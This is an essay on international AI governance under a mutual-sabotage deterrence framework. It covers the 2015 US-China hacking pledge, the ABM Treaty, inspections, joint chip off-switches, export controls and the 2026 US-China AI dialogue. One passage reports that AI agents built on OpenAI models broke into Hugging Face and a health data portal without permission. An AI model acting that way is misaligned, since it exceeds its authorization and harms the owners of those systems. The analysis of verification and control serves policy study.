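In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage, so China could still break into an American defence contractor to learn about a fighter aircraft, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer compete with the contractor.

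The security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were in China or working for the Chinese state. In June 2016, it reported that their successful intrusions had fallen from about 60 a month in February 2013 to fewer than ten. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Its figures cover only the intrusions it noticed, so a switch to stealthier hacking would look like a reduction.

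The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the agreement's announcement. By late 2018, a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the two presidents had agreed. The evidence suggests that any change in Chinese hacking was temporary and that the agreement did not start it.

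A similar agreement for AI might let states watch each other's laboratories but forbid theft. It would be just as hard to enforce, because a spy who checks for a recursion also sees the research methods.

Promises about sabotage have worked no better. In 2015, government experts at the United Nations, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, and they should encourage the reporting of software flaws, which is hard to reconcile with stockpiling flaws for deterrence. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report in December 2015. That month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

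The norms also leave each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. A government that added AI data centres to its list could call any attack on them a breach. Neither these norms nor the 2015 promise provides for inspections.

### The treaty that kept both sides vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a Cold War precedent that limited physical systems, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against each other's missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose formal understandings that states will not fortify their large data centres. They think fortification would be ruinously expensive anyway,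 but worry that even a rumour of it could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

The ABM Treaty also protected some spying. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and not to hide its own systems from them. An AI treaty could include the same promises. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an international ban on putting data centres in submarines or bunkers, which would be easy to accept because hardly anyone wants to put them there.

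Limits on missile interceptors were easy to verify because satellites could see the interceptors. Satellites could also see a data centre being buried, but not better passwords, stricter hiring or faster software repairs. States could therefore verify a limit on burying data centres, which would keep them exposed to missiles, but not a limit on security measures, which would keep them exposed to hackers. MAIM's supporters would much prefer the limit on security measures. A laboratory that deliberately kept its security weak would also be exposed to criminals and terrorists, who could not exploit a lack of missile interceptors.

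The treaty set no limit on attack weapons, and over the following fifteen years both sides added thousands of strategic warheads. Its defenders reply that the two countries would have built more if each had needed to overwhelm the other's interceptors. A limit on laboratories' defences might work the same way. If those defences did not improve, an attacker would have less need to keep buying better hacking AI, so the agreement could slow the build-up without anyone having to count hacking tools.

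### The US-China talks of 2026

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments opened a new dialogue on AI, a subject their officials had already discussed in Geneva in May 2024. The first session took place during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Neither man runs a military or intelligence service, the kind of agency that would carry out sabotage.

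After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He apparently meant that he opposed new restrictions, and he said China's position was the same.

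The two governments still had to decide what counted as an incident. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the next round to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger for a report is an AI agent that gets into computers without permission. Agents built on OpenAI's models did this in 2026 to the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, to a health data portal.

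The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an intrusion by AI agents for a deliberate attack. If it worked, the other government could use it to try to assure them that the intrusion was not an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would do this if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

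MAIM would make the channel harder to use. A government that reported losing control of a powerful system would reveal that it had the kind of project its rival had threatened to sabotage. A state that secretly sabotaged a laboratory would have to lie when the other side called to ask about it. Once either side had caught the other lying, an honest report of an accident would be less believable.

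On November 10, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on the 16th, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips, and China objected. On the 19th, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

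A day later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported a more specific understanding. Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would be the nearest thing to a shared limit on military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

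UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship can support.

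### Inspections in place of spying

If the two governments wanted to go further, inspections could replace some of the espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden military activity. Inspectors would distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre used to answer customers' questions, so that a nervous rival would not attack both.

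One proposal for getting round the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is to have AI systems do the inspecting. A program would read a laboratory's code and commands on the premises and report only whether the project complied, whereas a human inspector might remember a valuable research method. Its proponents admit that this is speculative. Each side would have to trust that the program contained no hidden instructions to steal secrets and that its host could not fool it. The program would also have to understand frontier AI research, so inspectors would need much the same capability that an intelligence agency wants for reading stolen documents, though they would use it openly and under agreed rules.

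How often inspectors visit matters as much as what they can see. Suppose a country has declared 20 large data centres and is running a forbidden recursion in one of them. If inspectors visit five at random each round and always recognize a violation at a site they visit, they have a 25% chance of catching it per round. Over a six-month recursion, quarterly rounds would catch it 44% of the time and monthly rounds 82%. These invented numbers are optimistic, since a real violator might move the work to another site. Inspectors would also miss any recursion at an undeclared site. Inspections therefore still require satellites, chip records and some human sources, though they reduce the need to hack into laboratories.

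### Off-switches that rivals hold jointly

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches", which they class as multilateral maiming. Governments would agree in advance on a way to shut a project down, so nobody would have to break in to do it. Their chapter on keeping chips from terrorists describes technology that could serve this purpose. An AI chip could require regular cryptographic permission to keep working, and disable itself if the permission lapsed or someone moved it to a forbidden country.

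The hard part is deciding who can refuse permission. If any one government could refuse it, that government could also shut down a rival's hospitals and banks during an unrelated quarrel. If every government had to agree before a shutdown, the violator could veto it. Letting a majority of several countries decide might avoid both problems, but the United States and China would have to trust the other members. The switch would also be a single, extremely valuable target for hackers.

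China has already shown that it would be suspicious of a joint off-switch. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed requiring location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any kill switch. A joint off-switch would require Beijing to agree to the kind of control it accused Nvidia of hiding, and it would not work on chips made without it.

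*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the laws, institutions and technical means countries would need to stop dangerous AI work whenever they chose. On that view, governments could start building it before they agreed a halt was necessary.

### Limits on chips and computing power

Abecassis proposes earlier red lines, at chip production or the concentration of computing power, which would reduce the need for spies inside laboratories. The factories that make advanced chips are few and enormous, and they depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A rival could watch for construction and count shipments without knowing what any research team was doing.

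Setting the limit early also gives rivals more time to respond to a violation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that countries could lengthen the time a violator would need by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But it warns that chips may not be the bottleneck for long. A developer that already has AI systems able to automate AI research might reach the prohibited capability quickly with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems, and proving that nobody had kept a copy looks very difficult. The main weakness of this approach is therefore that it works best early, when states have the least reason to give up the profits of ordinary AI.

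Export controls are a version of the same idea, but one country can impose them without an agreement. The November rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers and increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Enforcing such rules takes customs officers, corporate records and some intelligence on smugglers, but no offensive hacking.

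Export controls restrain only the country that depends on imports. Mint reports that the United States is investigating a chip executive over possible smuggling, so some chips may be getting through. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Controls could therefore slow China now but leave Washington with less influence over it later. They also don't stop an American recursion, the project China would fear most.

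### Rules about targets and approval

A declared list of permitted targets would limit how states use their hacking tools, but not the tools themselves. Governments might agree, for example, that the systems training a forbidden model were legitimate targets and that power stations, hospitals and ordinary cloud customers were not. The closest precedents list prohibited targets instead. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. At a summit in June 2021, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said Russia should not attack by cyber or any other means.

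Such a list requires very little monitoring in peacetime and could keep a crisis from spreading. But it leaves each side free to build as much hacking AI as it likes, and developers could learn from a list of permitted targets exactly which systems to protect. Such a list would also be hard to apply to data centres shared by many customers, whereas the Indian and Pakistani lists cover fixed sites with one owner and a recognizable purpose.

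Requiring human approval for severe attacks would also limit use of the capability. An AI agent might explore a network by itself, but a named official would have to authorize damage. The rule would work only with clear orders, software that waits for approval, and officials with enough time and knowledge to refuse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, warns that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

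The understanding that Bessent described would leave large gaps here. It concerns "major" military operations, and an intelligence agency might not consider secretly sabotaging a training run major, or even military. The victim of an attack also could not tell whether a person had approved it. But a government could adopt a human approval rule alone and would benefit even if its rival cheated, because it would be less likely to start a war by accident. This makes human approval the easiest of these measures to begin with, though it would not shrink an arsenal.

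### Whether threats or monitoring come first

Most of these arrangements need monitoring that the United States and China don't have. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to secure it, but Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible until the monitoring exists. In his MIRI essay, he considers whether a state could instead demand inspections by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented blackmail that other states would have reason to resist, and that any openness gained this way would need very careful checking.

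Hendrycks and Khoja want verification to grow out of espionage and sabotage, and they call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They doubt that states would hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and they think fear of sabotage would give them one. A developer that wanted to avoid sabotage would have reason to prove that its project was harmless.

This reply works if early spying is good enough to make the threat partly believable. A threat need not be certain to make a government prefer inspections, especially if its rivals might otherwise attack a harmless project by mistake. The Cold War offers some support, since American and Soviet satellites watched missile sites for years before the two countries agreed to protect that kind of observation by treaty. But the satellites never threatened to damage what they photographed, as an intruder in a laboratory's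 network might. The usual response to finding an intruder is to close the network, not to invite the government that sent it to inspect.

If states turn to sabotage first, they build the arsenal before they have an agreement that could limit it. Starting with chip records, satellite observation and an incident channel would give each government some information without that military build-up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that early agreements against secrecy may be critical, because states might never trust one another once secret projects become possible.

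### Whether an agreement would still need a threat behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break treaties unless someone threatens force, but the record is less clear. The 2015 promise on trade secrets came just after American officials let it be known they were preparing sanctions, so it was made under pressure but not under threat of sabotage. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Washington protested for years without attacking it, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

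The United States could be patient because a single radar would not decide the Cold War, but a recursion might produce a decisive lead in months. The usual penalty for cheating on an arms treaty is that the other side stops complying too, which is little use to a country already too far behind to catch up.

Large enough penalties could take the place of sabotage. Suppose a state gains V if it secretly breaks an agreement and succeeds. Its partners have a chance d of detecting the violation in time, and their response has a chance s of stopping the project. If caught, the violator also loses L, which could include trade and its share of other countries' AI benefits. On average, the state loses by cheating if L is greater than (1 − d × s) × V / d. The figures below are invented and assume an 80% chance of detection.

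| Value of successful cheating (V) | Chance that the response stops the project (s) | Loss needed to deter cheating (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 125 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 35 |
| 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 30 |

If the partners cannot stop a violator, the penalty must outweigh the prize, which is hopeless if the prize is lasting dominance. A moderate chance of stopping the project makes the necessary penalty much smaller. Partners could also reduce it by sharing the benefits of AI, which would make the prize less valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually end this way, with several countries supervising a slow recursion and sharing its benefits by agreement.

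An agreement probably needs some means of stopping a violator, but this could be a chip cut-off, a joint off-switch or a missile strike instead of a cyberattack. These take different amounts of time, which is why early red lines matter so much. The other parties could respond with sanctions and export bans if a violator needed two years to build factories and data centres, but only an attack prepared in advance would be fast enough if it needed six weeks on machines it already had.

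Hacking tools would be difficult to keep in reserve as a way to enforce a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that no working methods of sabotage would remain as each side strengthened its defences. To prevent this, states would have to keep developing new tools throughout the agreement, or agree to limit their defences in ways that nobody could verify. It also raises the question of whether there is a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". Devices that both governments had installed and could inspect would need no advanced AI, and they would not stop working when a laboratory updated its software. But each government would have to let its main rival place them inside its most valuable buildings, and trust that they would never go off by accident.
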